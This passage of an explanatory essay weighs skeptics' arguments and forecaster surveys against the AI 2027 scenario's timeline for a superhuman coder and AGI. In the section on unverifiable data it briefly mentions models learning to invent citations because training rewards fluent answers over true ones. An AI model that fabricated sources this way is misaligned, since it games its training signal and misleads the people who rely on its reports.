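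Marcus also warned against assuming that the doubling would continue. He calls this the trillion-pound baby fallacy, after a baby that doubles its weight in its first few months and would weigh a trillion pounds by college if it kept doubling. He thought chips, energy and tasks whose results a computer cannot easily verify might limit progress. He nevertheless called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a real advance and Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". He concluded that there was no need to panic, but qualified this with "(yet?)".

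Marcus attributed much of the recent improvement to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and software that verifies results. He saw this as vindicating neurosymbolic AI, the approach he favors, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He may be right about the cause, but that would not delay the forecast. A superhuman coder is defined by the job it does and its speed and cost, so it could use any mixture of neural networks and other software.

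In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The organization ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well an AI works out environments it has never seen. Astra scored 63%, and 99% with different supporting software. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and wrote that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". ARC Prize had found that Astra kept compact symbolic notes on each environment, such as which control did what, and Marcus found it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product worked this way. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and the best results where a computer can verify the answer. He described all of this as very tentative.

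Marcus rejected Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim at the launch that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus complained that Huang had offered no definition and said that Astra met only one or two points of Marcus's own ten-point definition. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues more generally that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so a high score does not establish general intelligence. This is a good answer to Huang but a weaker one to the AI 2027 authors, who also denied that mastering benchmarks amounts to AGI and whose first milestone requires much less than generality.

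In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) presented unreliability mainly as a financial problem. Marcus wrote that studies showing little return on companies' investments seemed to support his warnings, and that training costs and price wars left little room for profit. He answered the argument that the systems are becoming more reliable by saying they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested.

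Marcus could be right about this even if reliability keeps improving, and a collapse in funding would slow the growth in computing power that AI 2027 relies on. Anton Leicht made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that companies would need successful products to keep attracting investment. The scenario's authors replied that investors had valued Safe Superintelligence, which had never made a product, at $30 billion, and that private demonstrations would keep money coming in for the year or so that they expected an intelligence explosion to last. Their reply covers only that year. If the money ran out earlier, while companies were still working towards an automated coder, the explosion would start later.

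## The case that language models will not scale to general intelligence

Spending more on larger models would achieve little if language models could not reach general intelligence at any size. Several skeptics think these models lack something that more computing power and data will not supply. They name different missing abilities, and the difference matters for AI 2027 because lacking some of them would prevent automated coding, while lacking others would prevent only AGI in the wider sense of AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.

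| Alleged defect | Main proponents | Would it prevent automated coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on problems unlike the training data | Marcus, Lunt | Yes, if it extends to unfamiliar code |
| No model of the world with which to plan | LeCun | Probably not, because an AI can run a program to see what it does |
| No learning after training, and weak memory within a long problem | Lunt, Karpathy, Patel | Possibly, on projects that last months |
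| No good training data where nobody can check the answers | Marcus | No, but it could hold back research judgment and most other professions |

The AI 2027 team's general reply to all four objections is that its scenario does not assume ordinary language models become superintelligent. In the scenario, Agent-2 learns continuously, Agent-3 has new forms of memory, and automated researchers find the later advances. This reply works unless the defect in question keeps AI from becoming a useful researcher in the first place.

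### Problems unlike the training data

Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples but break down on unfamiliar ones. On this view, more data makes more problems familiar but does not teach the model to handle the rest. Research consists largely of unfamiliar problems, so a model trained on everything ever written could still fail at it.

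In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to AI 2027, the programmer Taylor Lunt (2025) divides human thinking into two kinds. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step processing, which includes arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking is the unconscious work that produces clever jokes, business ideas and scientific breakthroughs. Lunt thinks scaling has greatly improved models' shallow thinking but barely improved their deep thinking. He argues that models can pass a mathematics olympiad with shallow thinking because they have seen millions of similar problems. He bases his view on his experience of using models for real programming and admits he cannot prove it.

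Lunt also estimates that 90% of human thinking is shallow, which makes his argument weaker evidence against automated coding than it first appears. The superhuman coder has to run experiments that someone else has chosen, and much of that work may fall within the 90%. Choosing the experiments sounds more like deep thinking. Lunt is more pessimistic and predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not outperform most programmers, although he expects it to work unsupervised for much longer and to beat many video games it has not played before.

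*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reports the best-known experiment on the limits of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers chose puzzles that could be made harder step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying groups across a river. The researchers compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

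On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while writing less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that long reasoning delays the collapse in accuracy but leaves the same fundamental limitations in place. The result seems to support Marcus, since a person who understood how to move eight disks could also move ten, given enough time and paper.

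*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rebuttal published the same month, argues that some answers were too long for a model to write out, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves in a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Its human co-author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. To separate understanding a method from carrying it out, the comment recommends accepting answers in other forms, such as a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks.

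Whether the first objection holds depends on the size of the puzzle. Solving a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model needs about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to write down a move, 15 disks take roughly 330,000 tokens, more than the models of the time could produce in one answer. Ten disks take about 10,000, so the output limit does not explain a failure at that size.

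A collapse to zero also has a less dramatic explanation than a lack of understanding. Suppose that a model knows the method perfectly but gets one move in a thousand wrong and never corrects it:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The scores would fall almost to zero within a few added disks, even though the model understood the method just as well. Such a model would still be unreliable, which is Marcus's older complaint. But an agent with access to a computer could avoid the problem by running a program instead of writing out thousands of moves. The Apple experiment is therefore weak evidence against automated coding. It also used well-known kinds of puzzle, so it does not directly test whether models can handle something new.

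After the launch, the AI 2027 team took questions on Astral Codex Ten. One reader asked why the team expected present-day transformers, the neural networks behind language models, to reach superintelligence without a massive paradigm change. The respondent wrote that claims of fundamental limits had "taken repeated hits", most obviously from reasoning models, and that language models can generalize, reason and plan later parts of their answers in advance. But the respondent conceded that good objections remained about the speed of progress, how much remains to be done, and the unevenness of AI's abilities, which are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Another reader was unconvinced because the free version of ChatGPT still suggested fixes that the user had already said did not work.

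Neither side offered a measurement in that exchange. Later results are evidence against the strong form of the argument, which holds that models cannot cope with anything new. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments. These results do not rule out a weaker form, in which models can handle moderately new problems but not the very new ones at the frontier of research. That limitation would slow the later stages of AI 2027, where AI has to choose the experiments, more than the first.

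### A model of the world

Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In his account, people plan by imagining what would happen after each possible action and picking the action with the best result. For example, someone carrying a table through a narrow door pictures it tilted on its side before lifting it. LeCun argues that a model trained to predict the next word learns how people describe such events but not how to predict them. He wants AI to learn this from richer data such as video rather than from more text, because people seldom write down what everyone can see.

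A reader in the Astral Codex Ten question session raised a milder version of the same worry, calling a language model's knowledge "a map of our map of the world". The reader expected progress to come from models that first learned about objects in space and time, as a baby does, and then learned language.

Lunt argues that the shape of the networks makes the problem worse. GPT-3 processes text through 96 layers in sequence, but its widest layers contain 49,152 artificial neurons. He thinks a network this wide has room to memorize patterns that a person would have to reduce to general principles. It might learn that correlation is not causation once for psychology papers and again for software tests, without linking the two. He describes the result as 10,000 morons stapled together. This is a conjecture, since he does not measure how often models store the same principle twice. Companies have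 since trained models on far more text relative to their size, which leaves less room for memorizing.

Coding is among the activities that depend least on an internal model of the world, because an agent that is unsure whether a change will break a program can make the change and run the tests. Planning still matters for decisions whose consequences appear months later, such as how to divide a large system into parts, so lacking such a model could slow work on large codebases. It would be a much bigger problem for a robot or an AI running a factory, but AI 2027 does not need either at an early stage. In the Astral Codex Ten session, a respondent explained that robotics is solved in the scenario only after superintelligence exists.

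Another reader there thought the remaining conceptual hurdles might take lifetimes to overcome. Alexander answered that kind of objection in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how large the change would have to be. He says LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, though not language models. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The human brain is a neural network, so Alexander doubts that researchers would have to start again from the 1950s.

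He then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its usual mathematical form, if *T* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next is

T / (T + t).

The chance falls to one half when *t* equals *T*, so the median wait is as long as the time already elapsed. It equals three quarters when *t* is a third of *T*, which gives the date with a 25% chance. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning:

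| Size of the advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and language models (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander gives the first two columns of forecasts and stresses the first. A 25% chance of the new paradigm within three to five years means that even someone who agrees with LeCun should take AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s seriously. The last column follows from the same formula but supports short timelines much less. If AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, there is a 25% chance that it will not arrive before 2053.

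The rule also counts against the date in AI 2027's title. It implies that the chance of a transformer-sized advance within a year and a half is only about one in seven, not counting the time needed to turn the advance into a product. The rule treats all advances of the same size alike, so the next one might not supply the ability LeCun thinks is missing.

Alexander regards these waits as upper bounds. The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI may soon help them. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computing power ready. He also argues that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while the old one keeps improving. He expects that if scaling stalled, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and progress would continue from where it had stopped.

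The last step is the weakest. It assumes that one of the existing proposals works, whereas the nine-year median allows for the possibility that nobody has thought of the right one yet. It also assumes that companies have hardly looked so far. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that researchers at Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, were presumably looking already. If they have looked hard and found nothing, an estimate of a few months would be optimistic.

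### Learning after training

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the company normally freezes them before release. The model can use anything in the current conversation, but it does not carry what it learns into the next one unless someone saves it as text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave this as one reason he thought AGI was about a decade away.

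Patel had made the same point earlier that year. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. No set of notes would produce a good player. The defect could stop progress because human employees become valuable over months as they learn a company's methods and learn from their own mistakes, while a model with frozen weights does not gain experience as it works.

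Lunt is more concerned with how a model works through a single hard problem. A language model runs its whole network once for each token, and he writes that it then loses its working memory completely. He compares it to a person who must write one word every ten seconds and then forget everything except the words written so far. Such a person could follow a recipe but would keep losing the half-formed ideas that lead to insight.

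Lunt illustrates the limit with a puzzle that starts from the number 27. Each even number is halved, and each odd number is tripled and increased by one, until the result is 1, which takes 111 steps. Lunt argues that a network with 96 layers cannot work through that many steps while producing a single token, so it can answer at once only if it has memorized the answer. A reasoning model avoids this limit by writing down each intermediate number. Lunt accepts that this helps but calls it a hack, because an insight may not be expressible in words.

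He overstates how much the model forgets. As a transformer computes each token, it can consult its internal results for every earlier token, layer by layer. But its lower layers cannot use what the upper layers worked out for an earlier token, except through the token the model wrote. An idea that forms near the top of the network therefore cannot become the starting point for another full pass until the model puts some of it into words. This could still hamper long chains of thought, but it is a much smaller handicap than losing all memory every ten seconds.

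In AI 2027, OpenBrain removes both limits. Agent-2's weights change every day, and Agent-3 reasons in neuralese instead of words. Lunt thinks neuralese would help but would still lose information unless it were about as large as the network's whole internal state. He would prefer a model with a persistent state, though he doubts it should still be called a language model. Such models are hard to train and expensive to run, because chips do many calculations at once, while a recurrent model must finish each step before starting the next. He thinks they might even need new hardware.

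The order of events in AI 2027 weakens the reply that automated researchers will find the missing pieces. Neuralese recurrence arrives in March 2027 together with the superhuman coder, so humans and Agent-2 have to find it before coding is fully automated. Continual learning arrives even earlier. If a superhuman coder needs these advances, fully automated researchers come too late to provide them.

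Kokotajlo has guessed that there is perhaps an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough, such as neuralese or learning after release, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 22% over three years and 53% over nine. Alexander's rule gives similar figures of 25% and 50% for a transformer-sized advance, though the two were estimating different things. Both estimates imply that a timeline requiring a breakthrough should have its median in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's shorter timeline therefore depends on his belief that existing methods may produce superhuman coders without a breakthrough.

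Lunt thinks guesses of this kind deserve little weight. He notes that the forecast's four probabilities for what a superhuman coder might still lack range only from 15% to 30%, and suspects that people who know almost nothing about a question divide the probability roughly evenly among the options. He also calls the five-year estimate for overcoming a scientific obstacle guesswork, and asks why it should not be one month or a thousand years. Lunt says his own predictions also come from intuition, so his criticism makes the forecast less certain but does not show that the true date is later.

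Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether continual learning is hard or merely unprofitable. One cited AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's view that a system trained to imitate people cannot become a true continual learner, however much companies train it afterwards. Another replied that companies have little reason to let released models learn, because they bring out a new model every few months and each customer's copy would have to start again after every upgrade. The same reader pointed out that every model learns continuously during training.

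A third reader illustrated how well such a system would have to learn with the example of an AI that needs a hundred times as many examples as a person. Where a person might watch a task five or ten times, the AI would have to watch it 500 to 1,000 times, and it might need 200 corrections to drop a bad habit. The reader thought nobody could work with such an assistant. In the reader's view, AI might still transform office work much as machines transformed manual work, but it would not produce the far more drastic futures of AI 2027.

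That figure would rule out an assistant in a small law firm, where a person has to supply each correction. It matters less for code, since an automatic test can correct a model 200 times in an afternoon at almost no cost. An AI company could also retrain its model on its own codebase every few weeks, a slower version of Agent-2's daily updates. Keeping notes also helps, as GPT-6 Astra's record of each ARC-AGI-3 environment suggests. The lack of continual learning would probably do the most harm on projects that last several months, where a good engineer relies on experience that nobody has written down. The superhuman coder has to manage such projects, so this limitation could delay automated coding itself.

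### Data that nobody can check

In AI 2027, copies of Agent-2 work day and night in three huge datacenters to produce synthetic data (training material made by AI). Marcus objects that this works only where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. He argues that nobody knows how to make such data about the effect of a 30% tariff on the world economy or the course of a drone war between India and Pakistan, because people cannot verify the answers and barely know which questions to ask. He adds that developers of driverless cars have used synthetic data for close to a decade without solving self-driving.

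Training reinforces whatever scores well, so progress stops where the score no longer tracks the truth. If the judges cannot tell a sound forecast of a trade war from a merely fluent one, the model learns to be fluent, much as AI 2027 describes models learning to invent citations.

Marcus's argument barely applies to automated coding, because programming is his own example of a field where the method works. It is much stronger against AGI in the broad sense, since law, management and politics involve judgments that take years to prove right or wrong. AI research lies in between, because a researcher can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but each measurement uses expensive chips. To teach an AI to pick the best three of twenty ideas, a company would have to run all twenty experiments to find out whether the AI had chosen well. Training it on a hundred such choices would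 take 2,000 experiments. Small experiments cost less, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for part of this. They gave a 30% chance that much more computing power would be needed, which covers the case in which research skills can be taught but only with that much more. Lifland also expects planning and error correction to carry over from one kind of task to another, in which case practice on code would improve an AI's judgment in fields where nobody can grade it. Marcus replies in effect that this has not happened so far, since the gains from synthetic data have been "far from universal".

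The AI 2027 timeline could hold even if Marcus is right about that. OpenBrain does not need an AI that understands tariffs to automate its own laboratory. Economists can learn from a handful of past trade wars, which shows that learning from very little data is possible, and the team expects automated researchers to discover how to build machines that can do the same. But these researchers would have to make that discovery using skills learned from problems whose answers a computer can check, and such problems are scarcer for choosing experiments than for any other part of AI research.

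## What forecasting crowds and superforecasters expect

Even if language models lack some ability, researchers might add it next year or in thirty years, so the lack alone does not imply a date. Several groups of forecasters have given dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a chosen panel through LEAP, Metaculus pools volunteers' forecasts, and Manifold runs betting markets in play money. FutureSearch's professional forecasters put their own numbers into the AI 2027 authors' model. The dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the groups are forecasting different events.

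### How each group arrives at a date

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a forecasting panel that began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Both competitions were about world politics, so they are only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

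On most questions, each panelist gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The institute reports the median of these medians, so a LEAP date of 2050 means that about half of the experts gave an earlier median year and half a later one. In the first three surveys, about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, so the result does not depend much on the mix of experts recruited.

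For outcomes with no agreed test, LEAP panelists predict what the panel itself will later think. In 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance that panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", the scenario closest to the claims of AI company leaders. The average chance for "slow", in which AI stays near its current level, was 28%. These forecasts can differ from the chance of the scenario itself. For example, an expert might think rapid progress quite likely but expect colleagues to be slow to recognize it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* raised this objection.

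The panel's AGI forecast works the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first gave the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave the year, assuming that this happens. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

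These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the experts' overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. For a question about dates, each forecaster enters a probability distribution, and the site combines these into a community prediction with a median and quartiles. Its two best-known AI questions opened in 2020, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and one on the first "general" one. The general system must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try hard to expose it as a machine. According to the Longterm Wiki, it must also show skill in robotics and score well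 on tests of general knowledge and programming. Each question has had about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters.

On Manifold, people trade in play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's question and conditions. In April 2026 its forecast was 2036, based on only 23 traders. The forecast is an average, so a small chance of a very late date can raise it a lot. For example, with an 80% chance of 2030 and a 20% chance of 2060, the median is 2030 but the average is 2036. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* had 309 traders and stood at 3% in May 2026.

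FutureSearch is the only one of these groups that forecast the first milestone in AI 2027 using AI 2027's definition. Its team included a superforecaster, Tolga Bilge, and a leading Metaculus forecaster, Sergio Abriola. With the team's estimates of the gaps, the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave January 2032. The team then moved its median to November 2033 to account for events the model left out.

| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
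|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 |
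| Metaculus | February 2025 | First general AI system | April 2030 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | First general AI system | July 2032 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | First weakly general AI system | April 2027 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | First weakly general AI system | September 2027 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | First general AI system, on Metaculus's conditions | 2036 (average) |
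| Schwarz, for FutureSearch | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| FutureSearch, Schwarz's own forecast | April 2026 | Superhuman coder | 2031 |

The gap of about twenty years between LEAP and Metaculus may come from differences in the events being forecast, rather than from one group being far more skeptical than the other. Even similar crowds can give a later date for a harder event. When the general AI question on Metaculus had a median of 2033, a much smaller group of 164 forecasters on the same site put "transformative AI", a harder event, at 2044.

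### How the dates have moved

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has the longest record. Its median forecast was April 2030 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out. The median moved to July 2032 by August and later reached August 2033. It was October 2032 in late July 2026 and is now November 2030. That is only seven months later than the February 2025 forecast, so the expected wait has fallen from just over five years to just over four.

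Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) followed a similar course. Its median was April 2027 at the end of August 2025, August 2028 in late July 2026 and September 2027 in the newest reading. Because the median moved almost a year within a few months, a single reading is a poor guide to what the crowd thinks. The crowd's uncertainty is also much larger than these swings. In the newest reading for general AI, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

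The views of LEAP's panelists have shifted less. In its first survey and again nine months later, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more.

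FutureSearch moved in the same direction in April 2026, when its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) brought Schwarz's forecast for the superhuman coder forward from 2032 to 2031. He started from the model's date rather than the team's overall median of 2033, so he moved by one year rather than two. Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts later during 2025, closer to FutureSearch's, and then moved them about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. The crowds and the authors both moved later and then earlier, which suggests that they were responding to much of the same news.

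### Questions about the scenario itself

On June 12, 2025, Metaculus opened a series of questions that turn claims from AI 2027 into milestones people can check. The questions cover AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and growing government oversight. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, helped write the questions, so it had a say in which claims would be tested. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced the series but gave no forecasts.

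A low community estimate on one such question would not by itself contradict the AI 2027 team's views. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story, because an AI's exact goals are hard to predict. The team had to pick one possibility at each step of the story. Questions about how fast things happen are a better test, because they apply to many versions of the story.

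On one Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. The median of 357 forecasters is 28 months, and the middle half of the probability runs from about 8 months to almost ten years. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. The two periods start from different events, but the comparison suggests the crowd would put the story's pace near the fastest quarter of possibilities. Even 28 months would be a very fast transformation by the standards of earlier technologies.

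Manifold users have bet on AI 2027's coding milestone in *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025), which resolves Yes only if, by January 2027, an AI agent can completely replace any human developer, including in designing and monitoring systems. This is a strange version of the forecast because AI 2027 has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, two months after the market's deadline, and because the market leaves out technical work specific to AI research, which matters most in the story.

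The trading also shows that some market prices mean little. One bet of 10 units of play money raised the probability from 39% to 45%. Another trader explained a No bet with "If Yes we are doomed therefore no". That is a sensible way to bet if winnings would be worthless after an AI catastrophe, but it makes the price a poor estimate of the probability. The problem is smaller on Metaculus, where forecasters state their beliefs instead of buying a payoff.

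### Why the forecasters expect later dates

FutureSearch gave the most detailed reasons, and most of them concern the work that remains after AI has mastered short, well-defined research tasks. Schwarz wrote that the biggest disagreement was about feedback. Companies train models on ratings from people, ratings from other models and automatic tests. He argued that if a software project takes a person six months, researchers would need about that long to produce examples of it or to check an AI's attempts, so building an AI that can do such projects would be unlikely to take much less than six months.

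That argument sets a minimum time for a company that has to train on full-length projects. It does not fully justify FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months, since Lifland had already allowed six. Whether the other year is needed depends on how often the researchers would have to repeat the cycle, and on whether skills learned on short projects carry over to long ones. Lifland thought the skills mostly would.

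FutureSearch's second large disagreement was about big programs. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the size of the changes AI could make to a program to grow on a steady trend, much like the length of the tasks it could do. Schwarz and his colleagues thought that changing 20,000 lines in a program of 500,000 was a different kind of problem from the small changes in the existing data. It might need new training methods and artificial examples of good large changes, which would take time to get right. They allowed 11 months for this step, while Lifland and Jurkovic allowed three.

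They also expected costs to fall more slowly, at closer to tenfold a year than the fiftyfold AI 2027 started from. At the slower rate, a thirtyfold fall takes about eighteen months instead of ten. This assumption accounts for most of the difference between the two sides' estimates for this step.

FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months for problems that nobody had listed. Schwarz's leading candidate for such a problem was communication between agents. Even a team with a clear assignment, such as making a program run faster, has to decide which approach to try, who does which part and how to combine the results.

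Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, added objections that have less to do with what AI can do. Real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years, however fast the researcher thinks. OpenAI seemed more interested in consumer revenue than in using AI to speed up its own research. If progress took longer than in the scenario, governments would have more time to step in, which could delay it further.

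These wider considerations explain less of the disagreement than the technical ones. FutureSearch's model, which left most of them out, gave 2032 with FutureSearch's inputs and 2028 with Lifland's. After both allowed for events outside the model, FutureSearch's median was 2033 and Lifland's was 2030. The gap only narrowed from four years to three, so the choice between them depends mainly on feedback, large programs and cost.

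In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), Schwarz later checked the commercial argument against events. He found that OpenAI had moved further towards consumer products such as its video app Sora, and that Meta and xAI were not concentrating on automating research either. Anthropic was, and its staff used its coding agent heavily, but he thought it was also the company most likely to slow down if its models became dangerous. He called all this light evidence for a later takeoff.

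The same review contains a reason to doubt the argument. OpenAI had built a coding agent, Codex, apparently to compete with Anthropic's. A company that wants to sell coding agents has to improve the skills a superhuman coder needs, even if it has no plan to automate its own research. Commercial pressure could therefore speed up the first milestone while still diverting money and computing power from the later ones.

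By April 2026 Schwarz still thought the obstacles were real but doubted they would slow development as much as he had expected. He was struck by how closely some events had followed the AI 2027 story. The Pentagon had begun contracting with leading AI companies, Claude Mythos Preview had become a capable hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic had withheld it from the public. He still thought a superhuman coder in March 2027 was unlikely. His small adjustment is reasonable, because these parallels mostly concern what governments and companies do with powerful models. They are weaker evidence about how well AI handles vague instructions and huge programs, which were his main reasons for a later date.

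LEAP panelists also explain their forecasts, and those with similar forecasts often give opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey from late 2025, some panelists attributed the high value of AI companies and the rush to build datacenters to an investment bubble. Others expected better agents to greatly increase companies' revenue without a larger workforce. Panelists who believe in a bubble would expect growth in computing power to falter, while those who expect better agents would expect revenue to pay for more computing power.

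Metaculus users list similar considerations beside the site's AGI questions, including agents that reliably complete chains of more than 50 steps, long-term contracts for computing power, a loss of funding if an AI bubble bursts, and a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The first is a measurable version of Marcus's reliability problem. The last two resemble the shocks that the AI 2027 team gave as a reason for having median forecasts later than the dates in their scenario.

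LEAP's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster expects this by 2028, but both groups then allow about twenty more years for AGI. Much of the gap between their timelines and AI 2027's therefore falls after AI can usually complete a day's programming task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the same split among individuals. Some have late timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others, such as Ege Erdil, think benchmarks are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing most human work. This is an important difference between Erdil and Lifland.

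The panel expected slower progress on the tasks as well. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. Reaching eight hours only at the end of 2030 implies a doubling about every 23 months, and the superforecasters' date of 2028 implies one about every 13 months. Both rates are much slower than even the seven-month doubling in METR's longer record. Panelists who gave these dates must have either expected a sharp slowdown or not done this calculation. Before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at just over three hours, less than 1.5 doublings short of eight.

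### The authors' reply

The AI 2027 team invited FutureSearch to take part and printed its later date next to their own. The team also had strong forecasting records, including Lifland's first place at RAND, so there are careful forecasters on both sides of the dispute. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, published before ChatGPT, could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

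A good track record is a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but it does not settle the question. Most forecasting tournaments reward people for questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a long record of predicting when future inventions will arrive. The same limit applies to LEAP's superforecasters. There are skilled people on both sides, including a superforecaster at FutureSearch, which is a reason to give weight to several dates rather than adopt either camp's median.

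A stronger reply is that the scenario was closer to the crowd's forecasts than its title suggested. Max Harms, in an April 2025 response to AI 2027, observed that market forecasts of AGI peaked near 2027 but had medians near 2031. The AI 2027 authors' own forecasts were skewed in the same way. Schwarz quoted Harms's conclusion that FutureSearch's forecast roughly matched the market's and that Lifland's was faster, "but not radically faster". Schwarz broadly agreed, but warned that the market forecasts were for AGI, not the superhuman coder.

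The quartiles of the Metaculus forecast support Harms. In August 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by late November 2027, even though the question's conditions include robotics. Alexander gave a similar chance, one in five, to events moving as fast as the story. At the time, a reader could have fully accepted the crowd's forecast and still thought the scenario deserved serious attention.

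This reply does not work against LEAP. Its experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, twelve years after the events in AI 2027, so they can have put very little probability on 2027. Their whole distribution differs from the scenario's. A defender of AI 2027 could answer that LEAP's AGI is much harder to reach than a superhuman coder, and that the story depends on the coder coming first. But in the story, AI surpasses people at every mental task within a year of automating coding. LEAP's experts put about twenty years between competent programming and AGI, so they reject that step too.

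## Whether the forecasts are about the same event

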